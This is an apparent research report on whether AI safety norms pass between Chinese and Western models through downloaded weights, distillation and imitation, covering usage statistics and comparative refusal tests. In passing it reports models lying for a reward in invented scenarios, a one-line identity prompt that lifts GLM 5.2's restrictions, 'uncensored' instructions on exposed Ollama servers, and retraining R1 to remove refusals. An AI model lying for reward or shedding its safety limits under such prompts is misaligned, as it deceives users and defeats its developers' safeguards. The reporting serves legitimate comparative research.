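# Does cross-border use of AI models spread safety norms between China and the West?

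## The question, and the routes by which a norm could travel

Chinese and American developers of artificial intelligence build on each other's models, usually without any agreement between them. In May 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, released Composer 2.5, a model that writes software. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Anysphere started from Kimi K2.5, a model from Beijing's Moonshot AI that anyone may download. Evidence of borrowing in the other direction appeared in July, when researchers asked Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, who it was. In four runs out of ten, it answered that it was Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic. Three days later it no longer gave that answer. The LessWrong post *Does Distilling Claude Carry the Persona With It*, which describes the test, also reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had collected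 millions of exchanges with Claude for training.

Composer 2.5 and Kimi K3 both decline some requests, and people at some company chose which ones. Composer 2.5 may therefore contain choices about refusal that Moonshot made in Beijing, and Kimi K3 may contain choices that Anthropic made in San Francisco. But a safety norm is a shared expectation among developers about what models should refuse, how to tune them, or how to test them. A refusal carried over from another company's model does not yet establish a norm if the developers who receive it haven't noticed it or don't think it is right.

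### How a model comes to refuse

A developer makes a language model in stages. In pretraining, a training program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, as it processes a very large body of text, until the model predicts each next piece of text well. At this stage the model only continues the text it is given, and it may well provide bomb-making instructions if asked.

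A model's refusals to do what a user asks come mostly from the safety tuning that follows pretraining. The developer trains the model on requests paired with the desired answers, some of which are refusals, or has people rank competing answers and then adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind they preferred. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as translating abstract rules about acceptable content into working boundaries. Pretraining can also influence a model's answers. The paper cites earlier research that found state-controlled media in training text, and found that exposure to it makes a model more favourable to the leaders and institutions such media promote.

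A company that offers a model over the internet also runs software around it, called the serving layer. This software may add hidden instructions to the start of every conversation, block certain requests before they reach the model, or cut off an answer halfway. Users often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or the serving layer.

The researchers who tested Kimi K3 were able to distinguish restrictions in a model's weights from those imposed by an outside filter. They asked three Chinese models six factual questions on topics that China restricts, making 48 requests per condition. Alibaba's Qwen3 recited the official position every time, whatever identity the researchers assigned to it. GLM 5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, gave uncensored answers 17 percent of the time, and 85 percent when a one-line instruction told it that it was Claude. Those restrictions seem to be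 mainly in the weights, since an outside filter would return errors or stock messages, not write fluent paragraphs or relax when the model's name changes. With Kimi K3, Moonshot's server returned an error for 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model. Only the questions about Xinjiang got past the filter, and the model answered them with the official position. A user who avoided the filter would therefore still encounter some of the restriction, unless it comes from hidden instructions that Moonshot adds on its server.

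### What a download carries

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond DeepSeek* that users can therefore run such a model outside its developer's app or interface and adapt it to new purposes. Training it further produces a derivative model, as when Anysphere built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5.

Whether a restriction travels with a model depends on whether it is in the weights or the serving layer. Safety tuning changes the weights, so anyone who copies them also copies the tuning, which stays in place until someone alters the weights. Filters in the serving layer stay on the provider's computers. Airbnb, for instance, runs its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, as IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so conversations between those models and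 Airbnb's guests do not pass through Alibaba's filters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that older systems of information control stopped at the border because a regulator could compel only domestic intermediaries, whereas restrictions in the weights "accompany every downstream copy, fine-tune, and deployment". Their experiments could not separate the two layers, though they found greater reluctance to discuss Chinese politics even among open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, treats the same property as a danger to national security, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products, whose buyers may never learn where the model came from.

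The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the downloadable version refused to answer some political questions. They believe R1 was the first model to keep such refusals when people ran it privately. Until then, users had met them mainly in web chatbots.

Distillation transfers fewer norms. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without needing the teacher's weights. The student learns only from the teacher's answers to the questions it was asked, so if those concerned mathematics and programming, the teacher's political refusals may never have come up. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, using about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues gave all six models 10,030 prompts that R1 had declined. The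 models refused or gave a stock answer to between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of them, depending on the model. R1's most conspicuous restriction was almost absent from its students, probably because the samples contained few examples of it.

### Shared refusals and local ones

Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship", where R1 and a set of American models all refuse to answer, from "local censorship", where only R1 refuses. "Shared refusal" and "local refusal" are plainer terms, and they avoid calling it censorship when a model won't explain how to build a bomb. Shared refusals cover weapons, sexual material involving children, incitement to imminent violence and hacking methods. R1's refusal to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square is a local refusal.

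The two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 percent of a public collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A large share of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting, which made the collection a poor test of local refusal, so the researchers built their own. They gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write more, threw out any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 then declined.

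In 97.3 percent of its refusals, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and produced a template-like passage favourable to China. It refused openly in only 2.7 percent, so a test that searches for sentences such as "I cannot help with that" would miss nearly all of its refusals.

"Local" does not always mean "Chinese". DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, deflected or declined only 13.4 percent of the same prompts. Some of that drop comes from the method, since the prompts were selected based on R1's refusals. Still, such a wide gap between two models from one company suggests that a local refusal can be specific to either a single model or a country.

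### What could cross, and how

Refusal conventions, meaning which requests a model declines and in what words, are the most visible thing that could spread. Safety tuning could also spread if a second developer adopts the method or reuses the training examples. So could evaluation practices, which include the tests a developer runs before release and the results it feels obliged to publish. Chinese developers differed in what they had published about safety by late 2025. DeepSeek had published a 12-page safety report on R1, and Moonshot had published a section on safety evaluations for Kimi K2. Meinhardt and colleagues list technical reports with detailed benchmark performance for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, but mention no safety section for either.

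| Route | What changes hands | What could come along | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or adapting foreign weights | The file of parameters | Refusals that safety tuning put into the weights | The provider's filters, the tuning data, the reasons for the rules |
| Training on foreign outputs | The text of a model's answers | Refusals and habits of speech that occur in those answers | Anything the student's developer never asked about |
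| Imitating foreign tests and documents | Papers, test sets, published policies | Categories of harm, testing routines, reporting habits | The behaviour itself, until somebody trains for it |

Only the last of these routes requires anyone to read a rule and decide to follow it. A company can run a foreign model's weights for years without knowing which requests the model refuses. A developer that collects answers from a rival's model to make its own better at programming may accidentally copy a way of declining requests.

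Models and their outputs also cross the border in both directions. American companies now download Chinese weights, and Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of harvesting its model's outputs. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama, so if weights carry conventions, American conventions were the first to spread this way.

### Reasons to expect spread

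DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), a well-known work of sociology, describes three pressures that make organizations in the same line of business grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from anyone else an organization depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training from one employer to the next. According to the article, the strength of these pressures depends partly on how ambiguous goals are and how uncertain the technology is.

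Safety tuning fits that description well. No developer can directly measure whether a model is safe enough to release, and a wrong guess brings public embarrassment or worse. A newcomer therefore has good reason to train its model to refuse the same requests as the leading company's model, even if it has no view of its own on why they should be refused.

International relations has a similar theory about states. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe its life cycle. Campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade a few states to adopt the norm. Once about a third of all states have adopted it, the rest tend to follow quickly, because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy abroad, or have leaders who care how others see them. In the last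 stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, in 1930, and then spread to about forty-eight more in the next twenty years.

The same cascade could happen among developers instead of states. A few leading laboratories might publish what their models refuse, customers might start to expect it, and late entrants might comply to look serious. But Finnemore and Sikkink insist that norms "do not appear out of thin air" and that somebody has to campaign for them, as the banker Henry Dunant did for the neutrality of the wounded and of medical staff in war. That part of the theory fits poorly with unplanned spread, because running a downloaded model involves no campaign.

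Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in China, thinks the technology itself can spread norms, as campaigners do. In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, Zhang argued that countries which adopt the strong open-weight models China offers as a "digital public good" will "naturally accept" the standards and governance rules attached to them. Cheung and Wang (2026) describe the argument in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. They translate Zhang's name for the approach as "using technology to carry rules", which Zhang considers more persuasive and lasting than exporting rules alone. As they describe it, the forecast is about governments, mainly in the developing world, rather than programmers in San Francisco, who are subject to different laws and have more alternatives.

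American lawmakers also assume that AI models carry values with them, but they fear the result. In April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen wrote to Airbnb that firms adopting Chinese models are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026). Their November report adds that a company that brings in a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. The chairmen and a Chinese legal scholar therefore share this assumption, but their agreement is not evidence that the values reach the adopters, because each has a reason to think models are influential.

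### Reasons to doubt it

The chairmen's letter also gives a good reason for doubt. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Qwen because the model was "fast and cheap". Meinhardt and colleagues found the same motive among early users of DeepSeek's models, who liked that they were free to adapt, inexpensive to run and good enough. A company that chooses a model for its price is not endorsing what the model refuses to answer. It may never encounter those refusals, since a model that summarises customer support calls will seldom be asked about Taiwan.

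Adopters also retrain what they download. Anysphere spent 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total computing budget on its own further training, according to handyai. Training aimed at programming could preserve or weaken the original refusals, and the percentage doesn't show which happened. Other adopters target the refusals deliberately, as the American search company Perplexity did when it retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts to remove its political restrictions. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, whoever holds the weights "sets usage policies", and a holder who dislikes an inherited rule can try to remove it. Perplexity knew the Chinese convention well and rejected it, the reverse of what Zhang predicts.

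Actors can also behave as a norm requires without believing in it. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from the conduct it is supposed to explain, because otherwise the explanation would be circular. They look for justification instead. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, since without the norm it would have had nothing to explain. By that standard, an American product that deflects a question about Tiananmen because no one at the company checked is not evidence of a norm.

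Organizations can copy each other's outward form in much the same empty way. They conform to what Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, borrowing from earlier sociologists, calls "rationalized myths" about what a proper organization looks like. Decoupling means adopting the form while daily work goes on as before. For example, a developer might add a safety section to its technical report because serious developers have one, without changing how it trains its models.

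Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that three decades of research on convergence, partly inspired by DiMaggio and Powell, have neglected divergence. Chinese and American models could do both. Imitation could make their responses on weapons more alike, while the law makes their responses on politics differ more, because China requires providers to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity and American companies have no such duty. A study that reported only an overall refusal rate would show neither change.

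### Other ways to end up alike

Suppose a Chinese and an American model do refuse the same things in the same manner. Transfer is one explanation among several.

Both may have learned from the same text. Developers everywhere train on the public internet, which now contains a lot of text written by other companies' models, including refusals. Even a model that gives the wrong name for itself may have picked up the name this way. This also happens outside China. *Who Do LLMs Self-Identify As* reports that Nemotron, a model from the American company Nvidia, has claimed to be Qwen or ChatGPT.

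Shared research is a second source of similarity. The papers that Liu and colleagues cite for how safety tuning works date from 2022, and any laboratory could read them. Two developers who follow the same published method, perhaps with the same public training examples, will get similar refusals even if neither has used the other's model. This overlaps with the third route, imitation, but the work they imitate may come from someone else, such as a university group.

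Laws also overlap. Naseh and colleagues list sexual material involving children and plans for terrorism among the content that all the models they considered refuse to produce, and developers in both China and the West have legal reasons to block both.

A fourth possibility is that more capable models behave more alike, wherever they were made. The test of Kimi K3 gives this some support. The researchers offered models a reward for lying in five invented situations, such as claiming to have summarised a document that the model never received. The Chinese model Kimi K3 almost never lied, and neither did the American flagships Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Two smaller American models lied far more often, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in 74 percent of trials and Google's Gemma-3-27B in 87 percent. But GLM 5.2, a recent and strong Chinese model, lied in 63 to 69 percent of trials when it had no other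 instructions, so capability cannot fully explain the results. Willingness to lie for a reward is also a different trait from refusing dangerous requests, and the two may not be correlated.

Finally, governments may bring about convergence on purpose. In July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China promotes as a way to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. If one of those governments later writes rules that resemble China's, its officials may have taken them from a meeting in Shanghai rather than from the models its programmers downloaded.

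### What would tell transfer from resemblance

Shared refusals are poor evidence because every explanation above predicts them. Two models might both decline to explain bomb-making because of law, shared training text or ordinary prudence. An unusual behavior is stronger evidence, especially if it serves little purpose outside its home country. American law gives no company a reason to deflect questions about Taiwan, so if an American derivative of a Chinese model deflects them in the original's wording, the weights are the most likely source.

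The researchers who tested Kimi K3 looked for a peculiarity of this kind passing in the opposite direction, from Claude to Kimi K3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 prefaced its honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of responses, compared with 11 percent for Kimi K3 and none for GPT-5.2. Kimi K3's safety test results were close to Claude's and equally close to GPT-5.2's. If Claude's answers did shape Kimi K3, they passed on little of Claude's style, and the similarity in safety behaviour suggests a resemblance to leading American models in general.

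Comparing models by country cannot answer the question, however many prompts a researcher uses. Liu and colleagues explain that regulatory environment, training data, architecture and tuning choices all vary with a model's origin, so any of them could cause a difference between the Chinese and American groups. To avoid this problem, they keep a request the same and change only the country in it, from China to a foreign or fictional place. This design shows what triggers a refusal but, as they acknowledge, not how the model came to refuse.

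To find out how a norm reached a model, researchers need to test each route separately. For weights, they can give the same prompts to the foreign original, the derivative, and a similar model with no foreign ancestor. A refusal that appears in the first two but not the third probably came from the original's weights. The test has to bypass the provider's filters, or researchers will attribute to the weights refusals that the filters produced. For outputs, the cleanest method is an experiment in which two student models get identical training, except that only one is trained on the teacher model's refusals. Where no experiment is possible, dates can at least rule out some sources. A convention that a Chinese developer followed before its engineers had access to an American model did not come from that model.

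Evidence of a norm has to come from the reasons developers give. For example, a tuning team might cite a foreign company's policy as the standard to meet, or a Chinese laboratory might feel it must explain why it released a model without a test that American laboratories run. If an American company found a refusal in its product that came from a Chinese model, kept it, and defended it to customers, that would be stronger evidence for Zhang's prediction than any number of downloads.

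## Surveys and usage records: who uses whose models

Refusals can spread to a developer through a foreign model's weights or outputs only if somebody uses that model, so the amount of use limits how far they could have spread by either route. No one measures that use directly. Companies and researchers instead count tokens, file requests, adapted copies and mentions in scientific papers. Most of them record where a model's maker has its headquarters, but not where the model's users live.

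### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, an American company, lets software developers switch freely among several hundred models through one connection. It publishes weekly counts of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the total for the week ending 22 November 2026 was 210 trillion, and six of the nine busiest models were Chinese. Those six handled 111 trillion tokens. By then, Chinese models had outranked American ones for thirty weeks in a row.

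陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that the three American models in the top nine handled only 19 trillion tokens. But the nine models together handled about 130 trillion, and the comparison leaves out the models that handled the other 80 trillion. A single DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, handled 65 trillion, more than half of the Chinese total. OpenRouter's ranking by spending is also quite different. On writing software to a specification, the task customers spend the most on, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of the spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent. People give long, repetitive jobs to cheap models, so those models look more important when usage is measured in tokens than in money.

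The best-known figure comes from Bloomberg, which put Chinese models at roughly 60 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in mid-2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites it alongside an estimate from the financial site GuruFocus of 63 percent for the first week of July, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier. Both numbers cover only American companies that use OpenRouter, a much smaller group than all American companies. They exclude, for example, usage that a bank buys directly from OpenAI. OpenRouter has more than eight million users, mostly engineers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia article.

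*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who those users are and what they do. The team, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of weekly tokens, starting as low as 1.2 percent and approaching 30 percent in some weeks. More than half of all use came from outside the United States, judging by billing addresses, which can mislead when a company pays for several offices from one account.

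Chinese customers surely account for some of the demand for Chinese models, but probably not most of it. Only about 5 percent of tokens on the platform were in simplified Chinese, against 83 percent in English. Even if every Chinese-language request had gone to a Chinese open model, more than half of those models' traffic would still have been in other languages. This inference is rough because Chinese programmers often write to models in English.

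Some uses are also more likely than others to lead to a refusal. Programming, which seldom touches a restricted subject, made up more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, and 40 to 60 percent of Qwen's. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's traffic. Across all models, about 15 percent of role-play tokens concerned adult content, so these users had more chances to run into a model's limits. Aubakirova and colleagues cannot tell how often that happened, because they never saw the text of the conversations. They took their categories from an automated program that labelled about 0.25 percent of requests.

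### Downloads, derivatives and exposed machines

OpenRouter doesn't record the use of models that people download and run themselves. The usual source for those is Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there and found that total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, and American models had 723 million.

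These statistics count every request to the address where a model's files are stored as a download. A testing program that fetches the same small model every night adds one download each time, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, account for about three quarters of downloads. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these distortions but find that other measures, such as OpenRouter's, point to the same trend.

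A more serious problem for measuring cross-border use is that Lambert and Brand assign each download to the country of the model's maker, so a student in Hangzhou who downloads Qwen adds as much to the Chinese total as a startup in Texas does.

Derivative models bear more directly on the question, because someone has taken the weights and modified them. The Chinese share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. But many derivatives involve no cross-border use. For example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had built from Qwen.

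Counts of derivatives also mix copies that should behave very differently. The commission's staff counted models with substantial further training, but also quantized copies, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Compression doesn't retrain a model on what to refuse, so a quantized Qwen should keep most of Qwen's refusals, while a retrained one may not. Lambert and Brand exclude copies repackaged for home computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, so their count is the better guide to deliberate adaptation.

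SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on an internet scan, conducted with the company Censys, for computers running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own hardware, that their owners had left accessible to outsiders. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and then Google's Gemma2, whichever way the researchers counted. Llama and Qwen2 were both present on 40,694 machines.

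Llama ranks first in SentinelLABS's scan of exposed Ollama machines, which is a useful correction to the download figures, but people may leave old models on a machine after newer ones come out. The scan missed every computer left on the default private setting, so it may not represent Ollama users in general. A little over 30 percent of the exposed machines were in China, more than in any other country (The Hacker News, 2026). Some of those probably run Llama, but the number is unknown because SentinelLABS ranks model families only worldwide.

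The scan also found 201 machines, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to drop its safety limits. This count is a minimum, because the researchers could see only the instructions that machines exposed. Owners who had installed a model already retrained to refuse nothing would not need such instructions.

### The "80 percent of startups" figure

In August 2025 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, guessed that there was an 80 percent chance that entrepreneurs seeking money from the firm were using a Chinese open-source model. This was one investor's guess about the companies that approach one firm.

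The claim grew as others repeated it. Luong calls it a rough estimate, but says that 80 percent of all American startups are building derivatives of Chinese models. By July 2026, eWeek was attributing it to "research" by Andreessen Horowitz on developers worldwide, though only those who use open-source tools.

That restriction matters a great deal. If one startup in four builds on open models, for instance, 80 percent of that group is only 20 percent of all startups. The restriction also matches the firm's later wording. In April 2026 its policy staff Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, applied the 80 percent to "developers building with open source tools". Their essay asks the government to support American open models, and a high Chinese share helps their case. The figure is best read as an informed guess that Chinese models dominate among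 American startups that choose open weights. The Hugging Face data make that plausible but do not establish the number.

### Scientific papers, where the users have addresses

Researchers usually name both the model they used and the institution they work for, so their papers can show use in both directions. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate models the researchers had used from those they only mentioned. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin then looked at papers that relied on a single family of models, reasoning that researchers who pick only one have made a real choice. The table gives the estimated shares for 2026, adjusted for date and field of research. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

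| Model the paper relied on | No observed link to China | First or last author at a Chinese institution |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 9.2% | 37.1% |
| Other open-weight | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Proprietary | 72.3% | 47.9% |

Outside China, the share of papers using Chinese open models rose from 0.3 percent in 2023 to about 9 percent, still far below the 60 percent that Bloomberg found among American companies on OpenRouter. Published papers lag behind practice by months, which explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from who uses OpenRouter and how many tokens automated programming consumes.

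More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that up to 63 percent of the papers from Chinese institutions may have relied on a foreign model, if few of the proprietary models were Chinese. The true figure is unlikely to be small, because GPT is by far the largest proprietary family in the data. Many Chinese scientists evidently still use American models despite the obstacles. Missing data make the estimate uncertain, though. Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

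Dunivin also asked whether the growth of open-weight models meant that scientists had come to value openness. If they had, Chinese institutions should have favoured foreign open models too, and they did not. Dunivin concludes that the figures do not show "the diffusion of openness as a scientific norm". Openness is the most conspicuous property of these models, yet many researchers could adopt them without valuing openness as a principle. A refusal convention that most users never notice is even less likely to persuade them through use alone.

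Research use could still influence how researchers evaluate models. Among papers that used several model families in 2026, 62.1 percent included Qwen and 64.6 percent included GPT. Many of these papers compare or test models, so Qwen is now a standard test subject. These percentages do not show which tests researchers ran on it.

### American models in China

AI users in China mostly use Chinese products. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89 percent of online adults surveyed there in 2026 had used AI tools in the past year, most often ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek. Four other Chinese services each reached at least a fifth of AI users. In India and South Korea, where foreign products are legal, ChatGPT and Gemini ranked first and second. The contrast suggests that access rules are a large part of why Chinese users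 choose domestic products. Some respondents in China may also have hesitated to tell a pollster that they used a forbidden service.

China and US AI companies both restrict Chinese users' access to US models. According to Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, the Chinese government has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, citing its political content, but the national internet filter, the Great Firewall, blocks Claude and Gemini. OpenAI withdrew from China in 2024, and Anthropic has never offered Claude there, according to CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference*. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to any organization more than half owned by companies from countries it does not serve, wherever the organization operates. Since April 2026 it has required some users to show a government identity card and take a live photograph of themselves.

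Chinese companies have their own reasons to limit their use of foreign AI. The CUHK article describes a study by the finance professors Jiang Wenxi and Gao Zhenyu and three colleagues, who read more than 28,000 exchanges between listed Chinese firms and their investors from January 2022 to June 2025. Firms that avoided foreign AI but welcomed domestic AI tended to write about data in their annual reports, and seemed to fear that sensitive information would leave the country. The study did not find that cost was the obstacle. Firms that did use foreign models kept them to low-risk work such as translation and customer service. Investors appeared to approve of this caution. Share prices rose when firms announced they were adopting AI, but stayed flat or did worse when the AI was foreign.

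Everyone else can turn to a grey market. Zilan Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass customers' requests on to Anthropic and sell access for as little as a tenth of the official price. The buyers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists, companies and smaller resellers, and they pay in Chinese currency through ordinary payment apps. Qian draws on informal conversations and public listings, and gives no total for the trade. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, which is an indirect sign of the trade's size.

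A Chinese programmer who reaches the real Claude this way encounters more of American safety practice than an American who downloads Qwen does of Chinese practice. The requests run on Anthropic's own servers, so Anthropic's filters apply along with the safety tuning. But buyers cannot be sure they are getting Claude. Qian cites researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center who audited 17 such intermediaries and found widespread substitution of other models. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test on which the real one scores almost 84. Some sellers may send requests to GLM or Qwen instead, in which case the customer gets Chinese safety conventions rather than American ones.

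The sellers can also store every request and answer. Chinese developers told Qian that some sellers sell these records as training data, but Qian could not verify this. If so, developers could train models on Claude's answers without ever buying access to Claude.

### What users say they want

American adopters mostly cite saving money. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote in June 2026 that moving to cheaper models such as GLM and Kimi, along with other measures, had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. Lindy AI, a startup that makes AI assistants, reported saving 90 percent after switching from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek. In the Associated Press article *Meet the American techies who don't care*, Chan and O'Brien (2026) interviewed Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find sales leads and considers it "good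 enough". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, had moved many daily tasks to Kimi K3 and found it "snappier" than Claude. Neither man's reasons concerned what the models refuse to do.

In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Ben Jiang (2025) reported for the *South China Morning Post* on a survey of more than 1,000 users worldwide by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the United States, 71 percent of respondents were willing to use Chinese models, as were 87 percent in the European Union. More than half of the American and European respondents, however, would do so only if the models ran on computers outside Chinese control. This distinction about where models run bears on refusals, though the firm probably made it for another reason.

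That condition keeps customers' data away from Chinese companies. It also removes the provider's filters, though not any refusals built into the model's weights. People can also easily say they are willing to use a Chinese model, and the percentages do not show how many went on to do so.

Some evidence suggests that companies once worried about content as well. In May 2025 Nathan Lambert, who later co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that many Western companies would not use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own machines. He said they mainly feared that the models' outputs would bring Chinese values into their business systems, but also worried about hidden flaws in code the models wrote. Lambert admitted that this was hearsay, since a decision not to use something seldom leaves a public record. If he is right, those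 companies rejected the models partly because they thought a model's weights could carry norms. The growth on OpenRouter a year later suggests that at least some of them had since adopted the models because of their low prices.

The survey results from Artificial Analysis and S&P Global cover willingness, hosting, frequency of use and everyday tasks. They do not cover whether developers test a foreign model's refusals before adopting it, whether they have come across an unexpected refusal, or what they did next. Heavy use of Chinese models is therefore consistent with several possibilities. Most American developers may never have met a Chinese refusal, may have met some and trained them away, or may have decided they were reasonable and copied them into their own rules. Only the last of these would mean that a norm had spread. Similarly, sales of Claude access in China do not show whether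 Chinese engineers admire Claude's refusals or merely put up with them. A useful survey would ask developers to describe the last unexpected refusal they saw and say whether they kept it. It would also need to reach people who tune models, a far smaller group than the people who use them.

### How long the traffic may last

Users of these services switch quickly. In the November week when the Chinese lead reached thirty weeks, Chinese models' volume on OpenRouter fell by 6.7 percent while that of the leading American models rose by almost 30 percent. Aubakirova and colleagues found that most groups of new users drift away from a model within months. Even in the unusually loyal group that took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40 percent were still using it after five months. Many developers may therefore not stay with one model long enough to learn how it behaves.

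Government action can move users even faster. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic suspended both for more than two weeks. Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled between the end of May and the last week of June, when it reached 25 trillion tokens, 78 percent more than use of American models. KrASIA attributes the increase partly to companies' new fear of losing access without warning. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the controls do not explain the whole increase.

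The US government may also restrict Chinese models. Some government departments have banned DeepSeek, but private companies can still use it, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot quotes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions against foreign models built with stolen American technology. The congressional inquiry that began with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb was still under way on 31 July, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Some in the industry oppose restrictions, and Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that signed a letter in July supporting open models.

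TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned in June 2026 that people who reach American models through intermediaries risk espionage and the loss of their data. A month earlier, Qian had found the authorities fairly relaxed about developers' use of American models, so the warning may mark a change. Chinese companies could also stop releasing the weights of their best models, since nothing obliges them to continue, according to Nikkei's article.

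Any of these measures would affect hosted services far more than files already on people's computers. Kristy Loke, a fellow at the research programme MATS, contrasts open models with the telecommunications equipment that the United States banned in 2018, because model weights can be copied and customs officers cannot stop them. If the supply of new Chinese weights ended, American companies could keep running and adapting the versions they have, but would not receive their suppliers' later changes to safety tuning.

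## Comparative tests: how Chinese and Western models answer dangerous requests

If cross-border use had spread many refusals, Chinese and Western models should refuse the same dangerous requests. Since September 2025, several teams have tested this by giving the same prompts to models from both sides. Chinese and American models both decline most openly malicious requests, but the Chinese models answer specialised questions about biology and weapons more often. The Chinese models also differ greatly from one another in how easily a user can talk them out of a refusal.

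### Open malice and expert questions

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026), by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, is the fullest comparison. It tests K2.5, the Moonshot model that Anysphere turned into Composer 2.5, against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2. Clark reports in *Import AI 454* that K2.5 refused every request in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare models.

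By contrast, K2.5 refused significantly fewer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives (CBRNE) than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. These included some questions on dangerous virology. K2.5 was about as capable as the two American models in "dual-use" subjects, where the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

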